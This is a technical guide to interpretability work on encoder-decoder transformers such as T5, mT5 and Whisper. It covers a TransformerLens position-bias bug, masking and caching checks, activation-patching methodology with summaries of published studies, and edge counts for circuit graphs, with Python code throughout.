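In the February 2025 code, `HookedEncoderDecoder` uses the encoder's bucket rule in the decoder because TransformerLens calls the bucket function with `bidirectional=True` for every attention layer. The function also contains the correct one-way rule, but the coverage notes show that the tests never ran it. The T5 code in MindNLP, a language library for the MindSpore framework, passes `bidirectional=(not self.is_decoder)` instead. TransformerLens's attention class has no `is_decoder` setting to indicate which stack a layer belongs to.

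The class chooses the wrong row of the bias table from nine places back onwards:

| Places back | Correct row | Row the class uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0–8 | 0–8 |
| 9–11 | 9–11 | 8 |
| 12–15 | 12–15 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 100 | 30 | 15 |

A token 100 places back therefore gets the bias that T5 learned for a token exactly 15 places back. The decoder never uses rows 16 to 31 for earlier tokens, although those rows hold all the biases T5 learned for distances of 16 or more.

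The number of errors depends on the length of the target. With $m$ decoder tokens and a causal mask, there are $m(m+1)/2$ pairs of a position and a token it can attend to. The bias is wrong for every pair at least nine places apart:

| Decoder tokens | Pairs | Pairs with the wrong bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 9 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 1 (2%) |
| 20 | 210 | 66 (31%) |
| 50 | 1,275 | 861 (68%) |
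| 100 | 5,050 | 4,186 (83%) |

With ten tokens, only the last row of logits is wrong, and the error may be small because rows 8 and 9 of the bias table probably contain similar values. With 150 tokens, `gap` would show nine rows that match and then 141 that don't, which points to a distance of nine.

It is unclear whether a later release fixed the argument. These lines settle the question for an installed version:

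```python
bias = model.decoder[0].attn.compute_relative_attention_bias(10, 10)
print(torch.equal(bias[0, :, 9, 0], bias[0, :, 8, 0]))
```

They compare the biases for distances of nine and eight in all heads. `True` means that both distances share a row, so the bug is still there. The decoder computes its bias only once, in its first layer, so a user can correct it without editing the library:

```python
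attn = model.decoder[0].attn
rule = attn._relative_position_bucket

def one_way(distance, **settings):
    settings["bidirectional"] = False
    return rule(distance, **settings)

attn._relative_position_bucket = one_way
```

### Does the older class hide future words?

The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2024) passes no causal mask to the decoder blocks, so `HookedEncoderDecoder` hides future tokens only if its attention layers do. In the version in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), each attention layer builds a triangular mask and applies it if the configuration sets `attention_dir` to `"causal"`.

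The encoder and decoder blocks share one configuration but need different attention settings. `"causal"` would stop the encoder from reading ahead, and `"bidirectional"` would let the decoder see the words it is supposed to predict. The class can be correct only if the decoder block overrides the setting for its self-attention. The test run in the 2026 coverage report doesn't show whether this happens, because it never reached the attention code for T5's position bias.

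The causal test is necessary before using this class for teacher-forced experiments. Running the parity test on a short target also helps tell the two possible bugs apart. If the logits are already wrong with five target tokens, the bucket rule can't be the cause, and a missing mask is a strong candidate. A decoder input with only the start token would reveal neither bug, because it has no future tokens and no long distances.

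If the mask is missing, the user can add a large negative number to the entries of the decoder's position bias that correspond to future words. All the decoder blocks receive the same array, so this restores the mask in every layer.

### Cached and uncached generation

Neither TransformerLens class reuses earlier keys and values when generating with T5, so the cached side of the comparison has to come from Hugging Face. The port can then process the finished output in one pass:

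```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = hf.generate(src, attention_mask=mask, do_sample=False,
                      num_beams=1, max_new_tokens=40,
                      return_dict_in_generate=True, output_logits=True)
    cached = torch.stack(out.logits, dim=1)
    full = port(src, mask, out.sequences[:, :-1])
print(gap(cached, full))
```

`src` should be a real text with a long translation, because random tokens may produce a very short output. Dropping the last token of `out.sequences` aligns the rows, since the model never predicts anything after it.

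It would be easy to get the positions wrong when adding a cache to the older class, because its bias function numbers the queries from zero. If the decoder passes only its newest token, the function places that token at the start of the target and treats every earlier token except the first as a future token. The first generated token would still be correct because there are no earlier tokens to misplace. Calculating the bias for the full length and keeping only the last row fixes the problem.

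Comparing logits is more reliable than comparing generated words. When TransformerLens's developers tested Bamba, a decoder-only model that combines attention with another type of layer, the final generated token differed from Hugging Face's, even though the bridge's calculations matched the wrapped model exactly. Hugging Face's own model gave values up to 0.019 apart with and without its cache, which could swap the top two tokens because they were only 0.0027 apart. The small test model had random weights, which make such near-ties more likely. Researchers should check how much the original model's outputs vary before blaming the port for a different word.

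### Cross-attention shapes during generation

The shape of the cross-attention arrays that generation returns at each step depends on the cache and the search method. For one source sentence of ten tokens, each of T5-small's six layers gives the following shapes, where $k$ is the number of decoder tokens so far:

| Type of run | Shape of each array |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, 5 target tokens | 1 × 8 × 5 × 10 |
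| Greedy generation with a cache | 1 × 8 × 1 × 10 |
| Greedy generation without a cache | 1 × 8 × $k$ × 10 |
| Beam search with a cache, 4 beams | 4 × 8 × 1 × 10 |
| Beam search without a cache, 4 beams | 4 × 8 × $k$ × 10 |

Without a cache, each step repeats the rows from earlier steps, so joining all the arrays would count most rows several times. Taking only the last row of each array works with or without a cache.

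In beam search, the first dimension has one entry for each candidate translation, so taking the same entry at every step can mix rows from different translations. Hugging Face returns `beam_indices`, which identifies the candidate that produced each token:

```python
out = hf.generate(src, attention_mask=mask, do_sample=False, num_beams=4,
                  return_dict_in_generate=True,
                  output_attentions=True, output_scores=True)

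rows = [step[3][beam, :, -1]
        for step, beam in zip(out.cross_attentions, out.beam_indices[0])
        if beam >= 0]
pattern = torch.stack(rows, dim=1)      # head, target, source
```

Negative indices mark steps after the translation ends. A teacher-forced run on `out.sequences[:, :-1]` should give the same pattern apart from rounding. If only some rows match, the code has probably followed the wrong candidate.

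### TransformerLens's own verification suite

TransformerLens' `verify_models` script tests models in numbered phases. Phase 1 compares the bridge's components and outputs with Hugging Face's. Phase 2 includes checks that the hooks run, phase 3 tests compatibility mode with processed weights, and phase 4 scores the model's generated text. Phase 7 covers models that also take images. Each adapter lists the phases that apply to it, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*. If the list is empty, separate integration tests verify the model instead.

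The project's commit messages from mid-2026 give these scores out of 100:

| Model | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, XSum version | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MarianMT, English to German | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| T5-3B | 100 | 100 | 64.4 |
| M2M100, 418M version | 100 | 100 | 38.6 |
| IndicBART, an mBART model | 100 | 100 | 32.5 |

The phase 4 scores are weak evidence of whether a port is correct. M2M100 scored badly because the test didn't supply the token that sets the output language. Its output was still identical to Hugging Face's, and it translated correctly once the token was added. IndicBART had the same problem. Scores also vary between runs. BART-large-CNN's score rose from 67.0 to 78.7 after the developers reorganized the adapter code, and they attributed the increase to random sampling.

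One LongT5 checkpoint, `long-t5-local-base`, passed 233 of 234 component tests and failed only on the output layer. The checkpoint contains no weights for that layer, and its configuration prevents Hugging Face's library from reusing the embeddings, so the library fills the layer with new random numbers every time it loads the model. Two separately loaded copies therefore produce different logits, even without TransformerLens. A researcher could still study this model's encoder or its decoder's residual stream, but a logit difference would be meaningless. `long-t5-tglobal-large` also lacks an output layer.

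Another bug left dropout on during inference. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, and calling `eval()` should turn it off. The bridge's components passed this setting to the Hugging Face modules inside them but did not update their own. Components that recalculated attention themselves kept applying dropout, so the same input could give different outputs. The developers found the bug while testing a small version of Seed-OSS, a decoder-only model, with a dropout rate of 0.1. They fixed it and added a test that runs the model twice. T5's default dropout rate is also 0.1, but the bug would not have affected its attention if the adapter left the calculation to Hugging Face.

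The suite's perfect scores don't cover compatibility mode for T5 or BART, because those models skip phase 3. Trinity-Nano, a decoder-only model, passed phases 1, 2 and 4, but in compatibility mode its loss was 10.87 instead of 2.34 and one logit was off by 30.1, because folding didn't suit its normalization layers. A tiny model with random weights had passed the same test, probably because new normalization weights are usually all ones, and folding ones into a matrix changes nothing. So a parity test should use trained weights, and anyone who processes T5's weights should run the whole sequence again afterwards.

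## Activation patching when there are two sequences

On GPT-2, a patching experiment needs two prompts, a component to patch and a measure of the effect. On T5, the researcher also has to choose which target tokens the decoder has already received and whether to patch source or target positions. These choices can change the findings. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the prompts, the type of corruption, the size of the patched component and the metric.

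### Setting up the two runs

The procedure starts with two sources that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the detail under study. "That is good." and "That is bad." meet this condition if "good" and "bad" are one token each. They then differ only at position 7, counting from zero.

The next step is to use the same target prefix in both runs, so that a decoder patch can't carry over a difference in the German text. Here the prefix is the start token followed by "Das" and "ist", because both German translations begin with those words.

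The third choice is the target position. In this example it is the last row of logits, which should favour "gut" in the clean run and "schlecht" in the corrupted run. Longer translations offer many possible positions. In *Translation Heads*, a study of sentence translation in decoder-only models, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) chose the position by supplying the same correct translation after a clean and a corrupted prompt. At each position, they calculated the KL divergence between the two predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and patched where it was largest. The method needs only one teacher-forced pass per source, so it also suits T5. It finds the position where the source matters most, which may not be the word the researcher intended to study.

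For the metric, the logit difference (LD) is a good default. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it and normalize it as follows:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery $R$ of 0 means the patched run scores the same as the corrupted run, and 1 means it scores the same as the clean run. Zhang and Nanda found that using probability as the metric can miss components that lower the right answer's probability. If the corrupted run already gives "gut" a probability near zero, such a component has little room to lower it further. KL divergence is useful when there is no single wrong answer to compare with, but it doesn't show which word became more likely. Some studies use the log of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, which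 equals the logit difference for single-token answers because the softmax denominator cancels.

Replacing a word with a similar one is usually a better corruption than adding random noise to its embedding. Zhang and Nanda compared the two in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with word replacement. The two methods also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text, although they call their evidence tentative. The problem could be worse in T5's encoder, where noise on one word can reach every source position in one layer. Word replacement also supplies the wrong answer needed to compute a logit difference.

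The last choice is the site, the place where the patch goes. This code uses the `bridge` and `tok` objects for T5-small from the hook examples:

```python
def ids(text, end=True):
    return tok(text, return_tensors="pt", add_special_tokens=end).input_ids

task = "translate English to German: "
clean, corrupted = ids(task + "That is good."), ids(task + "That is bad.")
assert clean.shape == corrupted.shape
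changed = (clean != corrupted)[0].nonzero().flatten()

start = torch.tensor([[0]])
decoder_input = torch.cat([start, ids("Das ist", end=False)], dim=1)
right, wrong = (ids(w, end=False)[0, 0] for w in ("gut", "schlecht"))
assert right != wrong

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, right] - logits[0, -1, wrong]).item()

with torch.no_grad():
    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(clean, decoder_input=decoder_input)
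    high = logit_diff(logits)
    low = logit_diff(bridge(corrupted, decoder_input=decoder_input))

def recovery(site, positions=slice(None)):
    assert site in bridge.hook_dict
    def patch(x, hook):
        x = x.clone()
        x[:, positions] = cache[site][:, positions]
        return x
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
            corrupted, decoder_input=decoder_input,
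            fwd_hooks=[(site, patch)])
    return (logit_diff(logits) - low) / (high - low)

recovery("encoder_ln_final.hook_out")                        # must be 1
recovery("decoder_blocks.0.cross_attn.q.hook_out")           # must be 0
recovery("encoder_ln_final.hook_out", changed)               # every layer
recovery("decoder_blocks.3.cross_attn.v.hook_out", changed)  # one layer
```

The values of `high` and `low` are worth printing before patching. If they are close, the source barely affects this prediction, and $R$ will swing widely because its denominator is small.

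### What each site tests

| Site | Positions | What a high recovery means |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder residual stream after one layer | Source | This position holds information that the decoder later uses, directly or through other source positions |
| Encoder output | Source | The decoder layers together get the information from this position |
| Cross-attention keys in one layer | Source | The difference affects where this layer attends |
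| Cross-attention values in one layer | Source | The difference affects what this layer copies from the position |
| Cross-attention pattern of one head | Target and source | The head's choice of source positions matters, whether queries or keys caused it |
| Cross-attention output of one layer | Target | This layer brings in information that is enough to change the answer |
| Decoder residual stream after one layer | Target | The target position already holds the information by this depth |

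**Patching the whole encoder output** always gives a recovery of 1 when the two runs share a target prefix and padding mask. The decoder then receives exactly the same inputs as in the clean run, so it produces the same output. This happens for any task, so the result doesn't show where the model stores the information. The same is true of patching every source position after any encoder layer, or the cross-attention keys and values of all decoder layers together. A sweep through the encoder that patches all positions at once therefore gives a recovery of 1 at every layer, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that every layer matters.

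The full patch is still a useful test of the code. If the result differs from 1 by more than rounding error, either the hook is in the wrong place or the decoder is getting source information from somewhere else.

In GPT-2, patching the residual stream at every position after any layer restores the clean result, because the later layers read nothing else. In T5's decoder, the later layers also read the corrupted source through cross-attention. A patch to the decoder recovers exactly 0 before the first cross-attention layer, because both runs have processed the same German words, and exactly 1 after the last layer. The rise in between shows roughly where the decoder takes in the relevant part of the source, though it may come a little late because layers after the patch can still add information about "bad".

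In T5-small, patching position 7 of the encoder output replaces that position's cross-attention key and value in all eight heads of each of the six decoder layers, 96 vectors in total. High recovery shows that the position matters to the decoder, but it doesn't show which layer uses it.

Patching only one layer's keys or values at position 7 isolates that layer, since the other five still compute theirs from the corrupted vector. The single-layer recoveries may not add up to the full patch's recovery, because layers, like heads, can duplicate or depend on each other.

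A patch to layer 1's values can also affect layer 2's queries, because layer 2 reads the decoder's residual stream. The patch isolates what layer 1 reads from the source, but not the routes by which the change reaches the output. Separating those routes requires edge-level patching, which changes the connection between two components instead of a whole activation.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

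An example with one cross-attention head and two source positions shows why keys and values need separate tests. Each value here is the amount that a position would add to the logit difference if that position received all the attention. In the clean run, the scores before the softmax are (2, 0) and the values are (3, −1). The softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 1 = 2.52. In the corrupted run, the scores are (0, 0) and the values are (1, −1), so the weights are equal and the head adds 0.

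| Pattern | Values | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1.00 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.76 |
| Clean | Clean | 2.52 |

Patching the values alone recovers 1.00, and patching the pattern alone recovers 0.76. Together these make 1.76, which leaves another 0.76 that appears only when both are clean. If $a$ and $v$ are the clean weights and values, and $a'$ and $v'$ the corrupted ones, the full change is

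$$a \cdot v - a' \cdot v' = \underbrace{a' \cdot (v - v')}_{1.00} + \underbrace{(a - a') \cdot v'}_{0.76} + \underbrace{(a - a') \cdot (v - v')}_{0.76}$$

The last term is the interaction. The head shifts its attention to the first position, and the value there is also larger, so each change increases the effect of the other.

The direction of the patch determines whether the interaction between a head's pattern and values is counted. Putting the clean values into the corrupted run recovers 40% of the gap, and putting in the clean pattern recovers 30%. Neither figure includes the interaction. In the opposite direction, both figures include it: putting the corrupted values into the clean run removes 70% of the head's contribution, and putting in the corrupted pattern removes 60%. All four numbers are correct, but a study that reports only the 60% figure can make the pattern seem twice as important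 as a study of the same head that reports only the 30% figure.

An attention map shows only the attention pattern. In this example, it shows the weight on the first position rising from 0.50 to 0.88, but that change alone produces only 0.76 of the 2.52. A map can also miss a change entirely. If the scores were (2, 0) in both runs, the two maps would be identical, but the change in values would still raise the head's contribution from 0.76 to 2.52. Problems like these led researchers to intervene on attention heads instead of just displaying their weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this shift.

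Large attention weights can be misleading too. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured cross-attention in a 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 model as it translated English into four African languages. The end-of-sequence token received 78–87% of the weight. They regard it as an attention sink, a token that absorbs attention when no other source token is relevant, and recommend removing its weight and rescaling the rest.

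The end token may be only an attention sink, but the attention weights alone don't establish this. NLLB-200's encoder is bidirectional, so the vector at the end token could summarize the whole sentence. Patching the cross-attention values at that position would test this. If the token is only a sink, the patch should have almost no effect.

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention with the results of an intervention. They repeatedly set random encoder output vectors to zero and recorded how much the prediction of each word changed. Average attention weights correlated with the resulting importance scores at 0.52 to 0.75. Their correlations with the importance of the original audio were lower, at 0.49 to 0.63, as one would expect if the encoder mixes information between positions. Individual heads usually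 correlated less strongly than averages.

Papi and colleagues describe these figures as the share of relevance that cross-attention captures. This overstates the share, because a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only a quarter of the variance.

### The encoder moves information between words

At the embeddings, the vector for "good" contains the entire difference between the two sources, so patching it gives a recovery of 1. Each encoder layer can then copy some of that difference to the other nine positions, so recovery tends to fall with depth at position 7 and rise at the others. By the encoder output, patching another position may give a higher recovery than patching the word that changed.

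How far information spreads depends on the model and the text. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied the T5-XXL encoder in FLUX, an image generator. They kept the encoder output for one word or phrase and replaced every other position with a vector from an input made only of padding. FLUX generated an image from the result, and a vision-language model judged what the image showed. In about 11% of 15,950 pairs of phrases, the image for one phrase contained something from the other. For example, the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced an image of a pool table.

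The information moved backwards in 823 pairs and forwards in 835, so patching only the changed word and later positions would miss about half of this spread. The 11% figure is approximate because the judging model's answers matched those of human annotators on only 81% of a sample of these cases.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that one or two tokens usually carry the meaning of a whole phrase. The tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. Patching just the first token of a word could therefore give a recovery near zero even when the word is essential. It is safer to patch all the word's tokens together before testing them one at a time.

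In some tasks, the information hardly spreads to other tokens. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) patched ATLAS, an encoder-decoder model that answers questions using retrieved documents. They changed the answer in the document, such as from "Stockholm" to "Milan", so that ATLAS would copy the wrong city. Nearly all of the effect was at the tokens of the changed answer.

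This has to be true in the first encoder layer, because the two runs differ nowhere else. The effect also stayed there in later layers, which is more informative. MLPs in the middle layers had a larger effect than attention, and Farahani and Johansson suggest that these MLPs translate the answer into a form the decoder can use. The experiment shows that the MLPs matter, but it doesn't test what they do. One way to test the idea would be to check whether their outputs mainly change the cross-attention values.

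### Unequal lengths, leaked answers and stale keys

If the corrupted word has two tokens where the clean word has one, every later source position shifts by one. A patch at index 9 then inserts the clean end token's activation where the corrupted source has its full stop. The cross-attention patterns also have different widths. Padding the shorter source makes the arrays fit but doesn't line up the words, so the code runs and gives a meaningless result.

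If a replacement word adds a token to the source, the simplest solution is to choose another word. If that isn't possible, the researcher can match the words by hand and patch the corresponding positions. The unchanged words may still have slightly different vectors, because the extra token changes the relative distances between tokens in T5. Decoder sites avoid the problem because their shapes depend only on the target. A test that swaps the whole encoder output also has to swap the padding mask.

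This problem is easy to miss with speech. Whisper pads each recording to 30 seconds, so its encoder arrays always have the same length. The same index refers to the same moment in both recordings, but not necessarily to the same word.

**Prefixes that leak the answer.** Suppose the sources are "The doctor lost her keys." and "The doctor lost his keys.", and the experiment measures whether the model translates "doctor" into German as "Ärztin" (female) or "Arzt" (male). If the prefix is "Die", the feminine article, the decoder can predict "Ärztin" from German grammar alone. Patching the source then has little effect, even though the model used the English pronoun to choose the article. The prediction to measure is the choice between "Die" and "Der".

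The same thing happens within a word. Once the prefix contains the first token of a long German word, the remaining tokens may be obvious. In both cases, the clean and corrupted runs have similar logit differences. If these differ by only 0.2, an accidental change of 0.1 counts as 50% recovery.

Hugging Face's models can reuse cross-attention keys and values from an earlier call. If the researcher patches the encoder output but also passes a `past_key_values` object from the corrupted run, the decoder uses the old keys and values. The patch then has no effect, and recovery is zero at every source position.

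The opposite mistake, using a cache from a patched run in the corrupted baseline, is harder to spot. The baseline then already contains clean information, so later patches seem less effective than they are. Creating a new cache for each run prevents both problems, as does setting `use_cache=False` and passing no old cache.

### How mT5 recalls facts

The most detailed comparison of patching in the two architectures is *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a study of factual recall. It compares mT5-xl, a multilingual T5 with 3.7 billion parameters and 24 layers in each stack, with two multilingual decoder-only models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion, 42 layers).

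The facts came from mParaRel, a dataset of Wikidata facts with sentence templates in 45 languages. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Fierro and colleagues used English and ten other languages, and kept only the facts that each model completed correctly, so the results describe successful recall. For mT5, this left 1,543 of 3,853 facts in English (40%) but only 358 of 4,124 in Japanese (9%).

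mT5 learned by filling gaps in text, so its encoder received the sentence with a sentinel token, the model's marker for a gap, in place of the object. The decoder received the start token and the same sentinel, and its next token was the start of the answer. If mT5 normally wrote an article first, the researchers added the article to the decoder input. This fixed the target position at the first token of the object.

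To find which activations restore the fact, Fierro and colleagues added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored clean activations, either one residual vector at a time or the outputs of three consecutive MLP or attention layers. They averaged over ten noise samples and relied mainly on logits, because probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens.

In mT5, restoring the MLPs at the subject's last token had a strong effect throughout the encoder. The first subject token mattered slightly less. In EuroLLM, the effect at the last subject token was in the earlier layers, while XGLM's MLPs showed no early effect there. All three models had another important region just before the final layers, where both MLPs and attention contributed. The experiment corrupted the subject, so some effect at the subject tokens was inevitable. The noise and the three-layer windows also make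 the exact locations uncertain. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several layers together gives sharper peaks than summing single-layer effects.

In the knockout experiment, Fierro and colleagues blocked cross-attention from the last target position to chosen source tokens, four decoder layers at a time, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. Blocking the subject lowered the probability most in later layers, and they conclude that the subject reaches the last position only after layer 15. Blocking the other words lowered the probability in both early and late layers.

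The study describes the knockout as setting attention scores to zero. A replication should instead set the weights to zero after the softmax, or set the scores to a large negative value before it. The study also reports that mT5's last token passes critical information to itself through cross-attention. Cross-attention can't connect a target position to itself, so this result probably concerns the decoder's self-attention to the sentinel.

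**Which layers produce the answer.** To find where the object first appears, Fierro and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the embedding matrix. They counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked token was the model's final answer. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, mainly in late decoder layers with peaks at 19 and 22, and MLPs had a secondary role. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs extracted the answer in most languages, often when no earlier attention layer had done so. In English, however, attention did most of the extraction.

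This is good evidence that mT5's late cross-attention layers write the answer into the decoder's residual stream, but it isn't a causal test, because a layer's output can contain the right token without the final prediction depending on it. Patching the cross-attention output at layers 19 and 22 would test for that dependence.

**What the last position contains.** The patching experiment took the residual vector at the last position of an English run and inserted it at the same layer and position in another run. In mT5, this position is in the decoder, so the layers after the patch continue to read the other run's source. The pairs came in three types:

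- With the language the same but the relation and subject different, "The capital of France is" might supply the vector for "The language spoken in Germany is". If the output is "Berlin", the vector contains the relation but not yet the answer. In mT5, this happened when the patch was in layers 15 to 21.
- With only the relation the same, "France's capital is" might supply the vector for "La capital de Alemania es". An answer of "Berlin" in its English form means the vector already contains the output language. The clearest layers in mT5 were 15 to 19.
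- With only the subject the same, "France's capital is" might supply the vector for "El idioma oficial de Francia es". An answer of "París" combines the English run's relation with the Spanish run's language, which shows that the relation arrived before the language.

The results for patches from English into Russian show the main difference between the architectures:

| Pair | Output after patching | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
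|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation only | Russian run's object, in English | 51.4% | 63.5% | 36.1% |
| Same relation only | English run's object, in Russian | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Same subject only | English run's object, in Russian | 64.8% | 61.7% | 6.3% |
| Same subject only | Russian run's object, in English | 4.1% | 9.3% | 8.9% |

In the decoder-only models, the relation reaches the last position before the output language does. A patch between those two points changes which question the model answers but leaves the answer in Russian, which explains the high figures in the third row. In mT5, this mixture did not exceed 6.3% in any language, so the relation and language seem to arrive at about the same depth.

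Fierro and colleagues suggest that this follows from the architecture. In a decoder-only model, the vectors at earlier positions change from layer to layer, so the last position can benefit from reading them at different depths. mT5's decoder can read the finished encoder output at every layer, so it does not need to collect the relation early.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because mT5 is the only encoder-decoder model in the study and also differs from the other models in size, training data and training task. Fierro and colleagues leave open whether mT5 represents relation and language together or only reads them at the same time. Patching the cross-attention values of single layers could help distinguish these possibilities by showing which layers take in each kind of information.

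### Repetition in Whisper

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, used patching to look for the cause in Whisper large-v3, which has 32 layers in each stack. They collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to produce repetition. In each decoder layer, they replaced the output of self-attention, cross-attention or the MLP with its output on a clean recording. They also tested setting these outputs to zero.

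Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of the recordings, and layer 18 fixed another 13%. A single head in layer 18 was enough to suppress repetition by 78.1%. Changes to self-attention and the MLPs had no measurable effect. This contrast between sublayers is the strongest part of the evidence, because it makes it less likely that just any large disturbance would break the loop.

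The experiment is less controlled than the translation example. The clean recording isn't a matched version of the repetitive one, so the patch can bring in the wrong speech along with a healthier attention pattern. The success rates measure how often the repetition stopped, but a transcript without repetition can still be wrong. A stronger test would choose the layer on one set of recordings and measure word error rate on another.

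Glazer and colleagues also studied 153 recordings in which Whisper transcribed a likely word instead of the spoken one, such as "white rice" for "white lice". Replacing encoder activations with ones from white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of them. They conclude that the encoder already favours words that fit the context. This evidence is weaker, because white noise is a very unnatural replacement. A recording also seems to count as restored if patching any one of the many encoder components worked, so some of the successes could be chance. Patching a single site, chosen in advance, between matched recordings of "white rice" and "white lice" with the same transcript prefix would give a clearer answer.

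## Tracing circuits through cross-attention

Patching single components shows which ones matter, but not which later components use their output. A circuit analysis also tests the connections between components. Existing circuit-finding code leaves out the connections between the encoder and decoder stacks.

### The two-stack graph

Circuit studies treat a model as a graph whose nodes are usually the attention heads, the MLPs, the input embeddings and the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a node's input as the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. T5 fits this definition because its residual stream is a plain sum. In BART, a researcher first has to rescale each edge's contribution with the saved normalization divisors.

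T5's graph has two input nodes, one for the source embeddings and one for the target embeddings. Its edges follow two rules:

- An encoder component feeds every later encoder component, and the keys and values of every cross-attention head.
- A decoder component feeds the later self-attention heads, cross-attention queries and MLPs in the decoder, and the logits.

Every edge from the encoder to the decoder passes through the encoder's final normalization. No edge runs from the encoder to the logits or to a cross-attention query. Even the last encoder MLP has an edge to the first cross-attention layer.

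T5-small has six layers per stack and eight heads per attention layer. We count its edges by ignoring token positions and treating a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. An encoder layer adds nine nodes (eight heads and an MLP), so $1 + 9\ell$ outputs exist before the attention in layer $\ell$. A decoder layer adds 17 nodes, because it has two sets of heads.

| Receiving inputs | Sum over layers 0 to 5 | Edges |
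|---|---|---|
| Encoder queries, keys and values | $\sum 24(1+9\ell)$ | 3,384 |
| Encoder MLPs | $\sum (9+9\ell)$ | 189 |
| **Within the encoder** | | **3,573** |
| Decoder self-attention queries, keys and values | $\sum 24(1+17\ell)$ | 6,264 |
| Cross-attention queries | $\sum 8(9+17\ell)$ | 2,472 |
| Decoder MLPs | $\sum (17+17\ell)$ | 357 |
| Logits | $1 + 6 \times 17$ | 103 |
| **Within the decoder** | | **9,196** |
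| Cross-attention keys and values | $96 \times 55$ | 5,280 |
| **Total** | | **18,049** |

The 96 in the second-to-last row comes from a key and a value for each of 48 cross-attention heads, and the 55 comes from the source embedding plus 54 encoder components.

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same method gives the 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues report. Of these, $\sum 36(1+13\ell) = 31{,}320$ enter the attention inputs, $\sum (13+13\ell) = 1{,}014$ enter the MLPs and 157 enter the logits.

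Making the encoder output a single node would replace the 5,280 edges between the stacks with 151, 55 going in and 96 coming out. This graph takes much less compute to search, but it can't show whether a particular encoder head matters to a particular cross-attention head. The full graph grows quickly with model size. T5-large, with 24 layers per stack and 16 heads per attention layer, has 1,146,865 edges, of which 314,112 join the stacks. In T5Gemma 2, merged attention gives each decoder key and value input edges from both stacks.

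### Patching one connection

Circuit studies usually corrupt an edge in the clean run and measure how much the behaviour suffers, so they test whether the edge is necessary. For an edge from an encoder head to a cross-attention head's keys, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted sources with the same target prefix, and save every encoder head's output and the clean stream before the final normalization.
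2. In the clean stream, subtract the encoder head's clean output and add its corrupted output.
3. Apply the final normalization and the receiving head's $W_K$. The result is the keys this head would compute if only that one connection were corrupted.
4. Run the decoder on the clean encoder output, but give the receiving head the new keys. Its values and the other 47 cross-attention heads stay clean, and everything after it recomputes.

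In the code below, `hf` is Hugging Face's T5-small. The lists `z_clean` and `z_corr` hold the inputs to each encoder layer's `SelfAttention.o`. `x_clean` and `e_clean` are the clean vectors before and after the encoder's final normalization.

```python
@torch.no_grad()
def patch_edge(enc, dec, side):        # (layer, head) twice, then "k" or "v"
    a = slice(64 * enc[1], 64 * enc[1] + 64)
    b = slice(64 * dec[1], 64 * dec[1] + 64)
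    W_O = hf.encoder.block[enc[0]].layer[0].SelfAttention.o.weight[:, a]
    change = (z_corr[enc[0]] - z_clean[enc[0]])[..., a] @ W_O.T
    proj = getattr(hf.decoder.block[dec[0]].layer[1].EncDecAttention, side)
    new = proj(hf.encoder.final_layer_norm(x_clean + change))[..., b]

    def hook(module, args, output):
        output = output.clone()
        output[..., b] = new
        return output

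    handle = proj.register_forward_hook(hook)
    logits = hf(encoder_outputs=(e_clean,), decoder_input_ids=decoder_input,
                use_cache=False).logits
    handle.remove()
    return logit_diff(logits)
```

This tests only the direct edge. The original path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) holds the other attention heads at their original values but recomputes the MLPs, so its result includes routes through MLPs. The equivalent on T5 freezes the later encoder heads and recomputes the later encoder MLPs. The two versions can give different results for the same pair of heads, so a study has to state which one it used.

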